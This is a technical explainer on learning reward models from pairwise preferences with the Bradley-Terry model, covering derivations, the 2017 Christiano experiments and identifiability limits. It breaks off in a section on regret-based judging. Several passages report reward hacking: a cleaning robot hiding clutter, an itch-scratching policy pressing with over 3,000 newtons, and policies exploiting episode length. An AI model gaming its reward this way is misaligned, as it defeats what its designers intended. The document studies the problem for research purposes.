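# Learning Reward Models that Separate Intended from Other Behaviour with the Bradley-Terry Preference Model

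## Learning what is wanted by comparing behaviour

Preference-based reward learning trains a machine to behave in ways that people can recognise but find hard to define. A judge looks at pairs of recorded behaviours and marks the better one in each. A program fits a scoring function, called the reward model, to those marks, and a second program trains the machine to behave in ways that score well. Most versions use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

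### A robot arm that feeds a person

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) describes a physics simulator with six care tasks, including feeding. In the feeding task, a robot arm holds a spoon of small spheres that represent food and must bring them to a person's mouth without spilling.

The state is the situation at one instant, including the position of the spoon, the positions of the arm's seven joints, the direction the person's head faces and how hard the spoon presses. An action is a small change in the position of each joint. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function from states to probabilities over actions, so the same state can lead to different movements. As the policy runs, the arm moves, the state changes and the policy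 picks another action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment or clip is a continuous part of it.

Reward is a number attached to each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory or segment. (Textbooks often count later rewards for less; work on preferences mostly uses the plain sum.) For the feeding task, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write the reward as

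$$R = w_{\text{distance}}\,r_{\text{distance}} + w_{\text{action}}\,r_{\text{action}} + w_{\text{food}}\,r_{\text{food}} + \text{preference score}.$$

Here $r_{\text{distance}}$ is minus the distance from spoon to mouth, $r_{\text{action}}$ is minus the size of the movement, and $r_{\text{food}}$ depends on how much food has reached the mouth and how much has reached the floor. The preference score combines penalties for treating the person badly. In the simulator's default settings, spilling food on the person and food entering the mouth at speed each have a weight of 1.0. The weights are 0.25 for fast arm movement, 0.05 for force above 10 newtons near the mouth, and 0.01 for force anywhere else. An arm that feeds gently ends with a high return, while an arm that never moves receives the distance penalty at every step.

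### Why a hand-written reward falls short

Each weight in that formula is someone's guess at how much a dropped morsel matters compared with a hard push. *RDA* (2026) attributes the difficulty to using a single number to represent several objectives that often compete. In its example, a simulated humanoid with a human-designed reward reached a package but did not deliver it.

Guessing good reward weights takes a lot of work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Five of them saw only the returns that their weights gave to a set of example clips. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw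 a score for how closely their reward matched an expert's preferences between the clips. They made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded in 63% of trials. With groups this small, the difference between the success rates is only a rough estimate.

A reward can also omit something that its designer took for granted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much clutter is visible. The robot can earn that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This is usually called reward hacking, and *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists it as one of three recurring faults of reward design, along with redundant terms and a mismatch with what people prefer.

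*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined policies trained on rewards that language models had written and revised as code. One policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the reward supplied with the task even though it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons at one point. The itch-scratching task in *Assistive Gym* rewards forces below 10 newtons. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the fault lay in the reward.

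Demonstration is one way around the problem, but few people can demonstrate a movement for a body with many joints and a shape unlike their own. It is easier to judge recordings of the behaviour, especially by comparing them. A judge scoring a single recording has to decide whether a feed with one dropped sphere deserves a seven or an eight, and would have to give it the same mark tomorrow. A judge comparing two recordings only has to say which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots.

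They also tested whether comparisons make better training data when human inconsistency plays no part. A program supplied either the true total reward of each clip or only which clip in each pair was better. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

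Judges usually see short clips because, as *PAWS* (2026) notes, people find it hard to give reliable preferences over long trajectories. Even short clips can be hard to judge. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated from video whether policies had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for table-top manipulation (0.78) but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that video hardly shows. They rated clips one at a time, but comparing two clips would not have made the force easier to see.

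### From recordings to a trained policy

The whole process has four stages, and the feeding experiment of Tien and colleagues shows each of them without the complications of human judges.

To generate trajectories, the researchers first trained a competent policy on the reward given above, which they treated as the true reward. They then ran it with varying amounts of noise, replacing its chosen action with a random one in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of steps. The resulting trajectories ranged from tidy feeding to flailing, and the largest set contained 324.

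The second stage supplies preferences. Here the true reward determined them, so the trajectory with the higher true return was preferred in each pair. Pairing all 324 trajectories with one another gave 52,326 labelled comparisons. In a real project, people or other models would supply the preferences. *PrefCLM* (2024), for instance, uses a crowd of language models.

The next step is to train the reward model, here a small neural network that starts with random parameters. For each pair, the network scores every step of both trajectories and sums the scores for each trajectory. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two totals into a predicted probability that one trajectory wins. Training uses only the recorded winners, not the true reward, and adjusts the network to make those winners more probable. It stops when predictions on a separate set of pairs no longer improve.

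A reward model only scores behaviour, so the last stage trains a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the learned reward in place of the true one. In the experiment, this took a million simulated steps. The researchers could then check the finished policy against the true reward, which they had withheld. This check was useful because the learned reward led the policy to move the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it, although the model had correctly identified the preferred behaviour in 97.6% of pairs not used in training.

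With human judges, the stages tend to overlap. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept producing new clips, people compared some of them, and the reward model kept learning from their answers while the policy trained on it. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched two clips of one to two seconds each, and typically answered within three to five seconds. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. Training on 700 such answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

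### Judged pairs and set-based pairs

The same formula serves two rather different purposes, and much of the trouble with the method comes from confusing them.

One approach is to have a judge compare arbitrary pairs of trajectories. For example, the judge prefers a gentle feed to a clumsy one, and a clumsy one to a spoon jabbed into the cheek. The same trajectory can win some comparisons and lose others, and from enough comparisons the reward model can learn to rank behaviour from worst to best. The feeding experiment used 52,326 comparisons of this kind, although the judge was a formula.

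In the other approach, someone gathers a positive set of trajectories that show the intended behaviour and a negative set that show anything else, such as an arm that never moves, food on the floor or the jab in the cheek. Every positive trajectory then counts as better than every negative one, so nobody has to compare pairs by hand. This saves considerable labour, since 50 positives and 200 negatives yield 10,000 pairs from 250 decisions. But the pairs never include two negatives, such as a spill and a jab, or two positives, such as a good feed and a better one.

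The fitting procedure is identical in both cases, but with set-based pairs the reward model becomes in effect a classifier of intended behaviour. It gives high scores to whatever resembles the positive set and low scores to whatever resembles the negative set. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly if, for a given starting situation, the winner of each pair comes from one source and the loser, independently, from another. The score it recovers is then the log density ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more often a trajectory occurs among the positives than among the negatives. They note that a designer can meet this condition by generating the comparisons from separate "good" and "bad" sources. The resulting score depends on how common a behaviour is in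 each set, not on a judge's opinion of how bad a spill is compared with a jab.

Set-based pairs appeared early in the deep-learning literature. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), both surveys, report that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations to their comparison data and assumed that a human trajectory is always preferred to one of the agent's. This assumption is safe while the agent is incompetent but becomes doubtful once it performs as well as the demonstrator.

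Muslimani and colleagues object more generally to methods that turn preferences into fixed labels of "win" and "loss", because whether a trajectory wins may depend on which trajectory it is compared with. A feeding attempt that drops one sphere loses to one that drops none, but beats one that overturns the spoon. In a set-based method, whoever builds the sets has to decide whether that attempt counts as a win or a loss.

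### Origins and present use

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s in work on tournament results. Elo chess ratings use the same rule.

Researchers began using human judgement in reinforcement learning much later. In TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's individual actions. By 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag were learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, in problems small enough for a reward built from hand-coded features, while Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had fitted a related model to simulated preferences. Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach but replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks, so that it could handle Atari games and robots with dozens of moving parts. They also used clips instead of whole trajectories,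 and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times as much human time.

Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. The method is simpler in this setting because, as Lambert explains, the reward model gives one score to a whole response to a prompt. The language model's response does not normally determine the next prompt, so there is no long chain of states over which to add up rewards.

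According to Lambert's account of current practice, revised in September 2026, reward models have a secure role, but a narrower one than in 2023. Developers still use them to tune style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and to filter training data. Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code increasingly uses no learned reward, because a program can check the answers. Some methods also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

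In control, the method is still mostly a research tool, used largely on simulated tasks. Muslimani and colleagues used it in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 to train reward models for particular driving styles. They compared the standard fitting procedure with their own, which produced more distinct styles.

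## The exponential preference model and how it is fitted

The Bradley-Terry model turns the returns of two trajectories into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Most later work uses the version that Christiano and colleagues set out for short clips.

### From step rewards to a preference probability

Let $r(s,a)$ be the latent reward, the unobserved number that a step is worth to the judge. The two returns are

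$$G_1=\sum_t r(s_t^1,a_t^1),\qquad G_2=\sum_t r(s_t^2,a_t^2).$$

Returns can be negative and probabilities cannot, so the model raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each return. It then divides by the total for the pair, which makes the two probabilities add up to one. If $1\succ 2$ means that the judge prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2,

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{G_1}$ gives

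$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}=\sigma(G_1-G_2).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 where the returns are equal. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds in favour of trajectory 1 by $e$.

Suppose the steps of one trajectory are worth 1, 0 and 2, and the steps of another are worth 1, 1 and 0. The returns are 3 and 2. Since $e^3\approx 20.1$ and $e^2\approx 7.4$, the model predicts that the judge will prefer the first trajectory with probability $20.1/27.5\approx 0.73$. Reordering the steps within either trajectory would not change this probability. Christiano and colleagues interpret this as a judge who is indifferent to when things happen within a trajectory.

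Adding 5 to all six rewards gives returns of 18 and 17, and the probability stays at 0.73. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward. If the lengths differ, the constant does not cancel, because the longer trajectory's return includes it more times.

Doubling all the rewards gives returns of 6 and 4, and the probability rises to 0.88. The ranking is the same, but the model now describes a more consistent judge. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, make this explicit by dividing the difference in returns by a temperature $\beta$:

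$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{G_1-G_2}{\beta}\right).$$

With doubled rewards and $\beta=2$, the probability is again 0.73. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the differences in reward are large and judged carelessly or small and judged carefully. The 2017 formula in effect sets $\beta$ to 1, so the scale of the learned reward also reflects how consistent the judge is. The rewards therefore need rescaling before a policy trains on them. Christiano and colleagues shifted them to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games.

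### Two justifications for the exponential

Many other formulas would turn a difference in returns into a probability. The usual arguments for this one come from the psychology of choice.

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what else is on offer. If a judge picks a gentle feed over a spill three times as often as the reverse, adding a third recording to the choice should leave that ratio at three to one. If every item has some chance of winning, this axiom implies that each item has a positive weight and that its chance of winning is its weight divided by the total weight of the items on offer. Setting one item's weight to 1 makes every other item's weight equal to its odds against that item. Defining an item's return as the logarithm of its weight gives the formula above.

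The axiom in this form does not constrain the answers of a judge who sees only pairs, because there is never a third option. For binary choices, the classical result rests instead on Luce's Product Rule, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. Under this rule, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a gentle feed beats a clumsy one by three to one, and the clumsy one beats a jab in the cheek by four to one, then the gentle feed must beat the jab by twelve to one, a probability of 0.92. A judge who prefers the gentle feed to the jab by only five to one breaks the rule, and so does one who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The axiom and the rule give each trajectory a score. Treating that score as a sum of step rewards is a further assumption, which is more doubtful for human judges.

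The other justification describes a judge who sees each return with some error and picks whichever looks larger. Suppose the judge perceives $G_1+\varepsilon_1$ and $G_2+\varepsilon_2$, where the two errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and an error falls below $x$ with probability $e^{-e^{-x}}$. Let $\Delta=G_1-G_2$. Trajectory 1 wins when $\varepsilon_2$ is less than $\varepsilon_1+\Delta$. Averaging the probability of that event over all values $x$ of $\varepsilon_1$ gives

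$$P(1\succ 2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}e^{-e^{-x}}\;e^{-e^{-(x+\Delta)}}\,dx .$$

Substituting $y=e^{-x}$ reduces this to a simple integral:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-y(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dy=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

This argument assumes that the judge's error is added once to the whole return, so it is no larger for a hundred steps than for ten, and that it has the same spread for clear and confusing recordings. It also assumes that the two errors are independent, so the judge gains no accuracy from the similarity of two feeds that differ only by one dropped morsel, although a person would notice the morsel immediately.

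The Gumbel shape matters less. In an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the errors are normally distributed. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Holman and Marley with showing that Thurstone's model agrees with Luce's axiom if its errors are Gumbel instead. He then proves that other error distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and that the Gumbel distribution is the only possibility when there are choices among three options. So even if pairwise answers fit the logistic formula perfectly, the judge's errors may not be Gumbel.

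Normal errors with the same spread change the probability in the example only from 0.73 to 0.71. Bewley and colleagues found that the choice between the two models made little difference when they estimated the returns of whole trajectories. The models' predictions differ more for gross mistakes. If one return exceeds the other by 10, the logistic formula implies a wrong answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, while the normal version implies less than one in 50 million.

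### An allowance for random answers

Both figures are far too optimistic for a person who clicks through hundreds of clips. People sometimes press the wrong key or look away, and such slips do not become rarer as the better clip becomes more obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers uniformly at random:

$$P'(1\succ 2)=0.9\,\sigma(G_1-G_2)+0.05 .$$

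The 0.05 arises because a random answer favours trajectory 1 half the time. In the example, the allowance lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. It has more effect at the extremes, where it keeps the prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. A recorded answer that contradicts a large difference in returns can then plausibly be explained as a mistake.

The 10% is fixed rather than estimated from the answers, and it accounts only for random mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, notes that the standard formula assumes one particular kind of inconsistent teacher. Real teachers may have systematic biases of unknown type and strength, which may make the inferred preferences poor.

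### The loss and its gradient

Fitting adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a reward model $\hat r_\theta$ so that the recorded answers become more probable. For a single answer, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the judge preferred trajectory 1,

$$L=-\log\sigma(\hat G_1-\hat G_2),$$

where $\hat G_1$ and $\hat G_2$ are the returns under the reward model. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the judge had preferred trajectory 2 instead, it would have been 1.31. The total loss adds these terms over all the recorded pairs. If the answers are independent given the trajectories, minimising it is the same as finding the parameters under which the whole record is most probable.

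To see how training changes the rewards, consider the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\hat G_1-\hat G_2)}=-(1-\hat P),\qquad \hat P=\sigma(\hat G_1-\hat G_2).$$

Every step reward of the preferred trajectory enters $\hat G_1$ with a coefficient of one, so the slope for each of them is also $-(1-\hat P)$. The slope for each step reward of the other trajectory is $+(1-\hat P)$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises every step reward of the preferred trajectory and lowers every step reward of the other. Each changes by $1-\hat P$, which is 0.27 in the example, times a small constant called the learning rate. If the six rewards could change independently and the learning rate were 0.1, one update would change 1, 0, 2 to about 1.03, 0.03, 2.03 and 1, 1, 0 to about 0.97, 0.97, −0.03. The predicted probability would rise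 from 0.73 to 0.76.

The step worth 0 gets exactly the same push as the step worth 2, because one comparison contains no information about which moment decided it. The model can separate them only by using many pairs. A movement that occurs equally often in winning and losing trajectories receives pushes that roughly cancel, while a spill that occurs mostly in losing ones accumulates pushes downwards. In a neural network, the step rewards do not move freely, since they all depend on the same parameters:

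$$\nabla_\theta L=-(1-\hat P)\left[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(s_t^1,a_t^1)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(s_t^2,a_t^2)\right].$$

A training update that changes the reward of one step also changes the rewards of steps that the network treats as similar. This lets the model score behaviour that no one has judged, but it can also spread a mistake from one step to others.

The size of the push depends on how far the preferred trajectory leads under the current model:

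| Lead of the preferred trajectory | Predicted probability | Loss | Push per step | Push per step with the 10% allowance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 | 0.107 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Once the model orders a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair has almost no further influence. Ninety pairs ordered correctly by a margin of 5 produce a combined push of about 0.60, less than the push from a single pair ordered wrongly by a margin of 1. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with similar scores and pairs in the wrong order. But the push never reaches zero, so if a model can order every pair correctly, the scores keep drifting apart.

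### Answers that the model cannot fit

Under the plain loss, a pair that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin continues to produce a gradient of nearly maximum size. This helps if the model is wrong. If the answer was a mistake, or depended on something missing from the model's input, the gradient doesn't help and may make the model worse.

Muslimani and colleagues found a case of this in their Gran Turismo 7 experiments. To learn a reward for fast driving, they labelled 1,429 pairs of recorded drives by lap time. They trained only the reward model's weight for progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed. Training with the standard loss gave a weight of 0.5, half the simulator's default of 1.0. The weight stopped growing because large gradients from a subset of pairs that the model got wrong offset the gradients from the pairs it got right.

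Their alternative, Soft-TAC, replaces the loss for each pair with $1-\tanh(\alpha(\hat G_1-\hat G_2))$, where trajectory 1 is the preferred one and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. This curve is flat at both ends, so pairs the model misorders by a wide margin contribute almost no gradient, as do pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin. Fitting with Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0. Agents trained on that reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, against 277.7 for the standard loss, and left 1.2 laps incomplete instead of 11.0.

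The advantage was less clear on other tasks. On the spacecraft-landing task, agents landed on the pad in 70% of trials with Soft-TAC and 50% with the standard loss, a difference that could be due to chance over ten training runs. Soft-TAC did somewhat better on one simulated robot task and about the same on another, and again neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also used the standard loss without the 2017 allowance for random answers. As the last column of the table shows, that allowance already weakens the push from badly misordered pairs. The push peaks at about 0.63, when the preferred trajectory trails by about 1.5, and then falls. The driving result is therefore evidence against the plain loss, but not necessarily against the version with the allowance.

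### The training loop

The loss applies to any collection of answers. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, that collection grows while the policy learns, and three reward networks learn from it side by side. In outline:

1. Run the current policy and record its behaviour. At the start, the policy acts at random.
2. Cut the recordings into clips of equal length and form about ten times as many candidate pairs as the judge will see.
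3. Let each reward network predict the winner of every candidate pair. Send the judge the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
4. Record the answer as a pair of weights $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$. A win for clip 1 is $(1,0)$, a win for clip 2 is $(0,1)$ and a tie is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Discard the pair if the judge cannot tell.
5. Train each network on its own random resample of the answers, by gradient steps on
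$$-\sum\left[\mu_1\log P'(1\succ2)+\mu_2\log P'(2\succ1)\right].$$
6. Rescale the networks' outputs separately and average them to obtain the reward.
7. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward, then return to step 1.

In practice these steps ran in parallel.

The loss on a tie is lowest when the model predicts a probability of one half, so training on a tie moves the two predicted returns closer together. Under the plain loss, the gradient with respect to the difference in returns is $\hat P-\tfrac12$. Ties were common in Atari games, where two short clips often both earn no reward. If a pair is discarded instead, only the other comparisons affect how the model scores those clips.

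Averaging the group of networks, called an ensemble, reduces the effect of errors specific to one network, and disagreement among the networks shows where the answers so far leave the reward uncertain. The researchers made the networks differ by drawing each one's training set from the same answers with replacement, so that some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. They held out a fraction $1/e$ of the answers (about 37%, the share that such a draw misses on average) to check each network. They penalised large parameters and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

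Choosing pairs by disagreement worked less reliably. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ideally, a program would estimate how much each answer would improve the final policy, but that is much harder to calculate. Bewley and colleagues found that comparing each new trajectory with randomly chosen earlier ones was satisfactory.

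For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the initial random policy, so that the reward model had data to learn from before the policy began training on its rewards. The rate of comparisons then fell during training. In the Atari experiments, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that early clips did not outweigh those showing the policy's current behaviour.

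### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested this procedure on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. They also removed indirect clues to the reward by blacking out the score in the games. In the robot tasks, they no longer ended an episode when the robot fell over, because the agent could have inferred from the early ending that it had failed. They replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

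Alongside the human judges, the researchers used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The model assumes a judge who sometimes errs, and this program never does, but the method still worked. On the robot tasks, training with 700 human answers had nearly matched training on the true reward, and training with 1,400 answers from the program did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward is higher for behaviour that usually leads to success, and so guides the policy earlier. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. For a four-legged robot, they did better than the program's, apparently because the instructions told contractors to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

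The researchers' instructions matched the judging task closely to the formula. They told contractors to judge only the events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. For a robot arm reaching for a dot, being near for a while and then far counted as worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. A sum of step rewards can reproduce that preference only if the penalty grows faster than the distance.

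The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it. Training on 5,500 human answers usually gave results similar to or slightly worse than training on the program's answers, and often comparable to using 40% fewer of the program's answers. With human judges the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, but the contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

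Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a driver in the game Enduro to stay level with other cars. They again judged the clips themselves.

They then removed parts of the procedure one at a time, using the program as judge. Collecting all the answers at the start was especially harmful, because the policy later reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. Single frames also worked poorly in place of clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that judges could understand without spending most of their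 time working out the situation.

The human results come from one training run per task, while the program's results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games, so small differences between them mean little. The evidence for savings in human effort is stronger. Christiano and colleagues state in the published abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions. The Atari figures imply about 0.5%, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 of the 50 million steps. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run, so labour no longer dominated the cost.

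### Later practice

The formula and loss have changed little in control. According to Muslimani and colleagues, most methods still follow the 2017 framework closely and add techniques to reduce the number of answers needed or train the policy better. The original experiments used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) describes two successors that use data more efficiently. PEBBLE (2021) reuses older experience and lets the agent practise before anyone judges it, and SURF (2022) also learns from clips that no one has labelled.

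The judge is often a program instead of a person. Yu and colleagues use automatic tests, such as whether the robot stays upright and how fast it moves, and a procedure that uses the results to decide which of two trajectories is closer to passing. Their loss is the cross-entropy above, with ties labelled one half. To keep the numbers stable, they also penalize updates that move a trajectory's return far from its previous value. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained on hand-written rewards.

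They also fit the model in two stages. One network scores whole trajectories from their test results, and another then learns step rewards whose sum matches each score. Bewley and colleagues likewise estimate a return for each trajectory first. They then divide the possible steps into about twenty groups by simple rules, such as whether a measurement exceeds a threshold. Each group's reward is an average of the trajectories' returns, weighted by the time each trajectory spends in the group. The resulting reward function is broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft-handling tasks, and a person can read all of it.

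For language models, where the reward model scores a complete response, Lambert still begins with the Bradley-Terry loss and then covers variants. Some account for how strongly the judge preferred the winner, and others use a language model's judgement instead of a trained score. Other losses handle judgements over several responses at once, where the choice of formula matters more than it does for pairs. With three or more responses, Luce's axiom constrains the answers directly, and Yellott showed that only Gumbel errors reproduce it within Thurstone's framework.

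## Where the accumulated-reward assumption fails

Even if a judge follows the exponential rule exactly, their preferences don't fully determine the reward. Many judges probably don't follow it, because they consider more than the rewards collected within a clip.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward leaves the predicted preference between two trajectories unchanged only if they have the same length. If the first has $T_1$ steps and the second has $T_2$, the log odds that the first is preferred change by $c(T_1-T_2)$. With lengths of 5 and 3, adding 1 per step raises the log odds of the longer trajectory by 2. If the two returns were equal before, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the longer trajectory rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

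A reward model can therefore fit the preferences using length instead of quality. Suppose that successful feeds take longer than failed ones, because a failed attempt ends as soon as the spoon drops. The model can then lower its loss by giving every step the same positive reward, without learning to tell a full spoon from an empty one. If trajectory 1 is preferred, the derivative of the loss with respect to this constant is $-(1-\hat P)(T_1-T_2)$, so each comparison in which the preferred trajectory is longer pushes the constant up. A policy trained on this reward model gets more reward by prolonging the episode. If successes are usually shorter than failures, the constant becomes negative and the policy gets more reward by ending the episode, perhaps by dropping the spoon. Dividing each return by its number of steps stops length from deciding the comparison, but the constant then cancels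 again, so the preferences cannot determine it.

Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if all episodes last equally long, since it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If behaviour can end an episode early, the constant can reverse which behaviour is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) gives the example of a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the best policy now avoids the goal forever. A judge who compares the sums of equally long segments gives the same answers under both rewards. In the paper's grid experiments, the standard model performed catastrophically until the researchers added a workaround. The paper suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers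 often force all episodes to the same length.

Comparing segments of different lengths can also help determine the constant. If the designer sets the reward to zero after an episode ends, a segment that finishes early stops collecting the constant while the other continues to collect it. This works only if the judge weighs the extra steps.

Scale causes less trouble, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. The proportions between rewards do matter, though, and under the standard model a judge who never errs may not reveal them. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. A judge who never errs ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, with the win first, the safe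 result second and the loss last.

The choices of a judge who sometimes errs reveal more about the rewards than those of one who never errs, because how often the judge errs depends on the size of the differences in reward. If the rewards in this example are divided by ten, the win is worth 1.1 or 0.9, and the model predicts that the judge will prefer it to the safe result in 75% or 71% of comparisons, respectively. Distinguishing these two rates would take several hundred answers to the same question.

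Comparisons of short clips may not reveal the relative sizes of rewards, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a robot can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 2, or in two steps with a smaller penalty each. The two-step route is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 0.5, but worse if each has a penalty of 1.5. A judge who compares single steps and consistently prefers the smaller penalty would give the same answers in both cases, so those answers can't show which route is better.

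Potential-based shaping is a subtler ambiguity. A designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Designers use such terms to reward progress, for instance by giving states a higher potential when the spoon is nearer the mouth. Along a trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, so the return changes only by $\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$. If every episode finishes in a state with potential zero, all complete trajectories from the same start change by the same amount, and the best policy is unaffected.

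A segment usually ends before the episode does, so its shaped return still includes the change in potential. For example, two three-step segments might each have a reward of −1 per step. In one, the spoon approaches the mouth and the potential rises from −2 to −1. In the other, it retreats and the potential falls from −1 to −2. Under the original reward, both returns are −3, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers the approach is 0.50. Under the shaped reward, the returns are −2 and −4, and the probability is 0.88. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore give different predicted preferences. If a judge gives credit for progress, as the contractors did in Enduro, the standard fit can recover a shaped version of the true reward.

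### Judging decisions instead of sums

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a segment are. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return to expect after taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The difference is what the action costs compared with the best available one. The regret $\rho$ of a segment is the sum of these costs, and the judge tends to prefer the segment with less of it:

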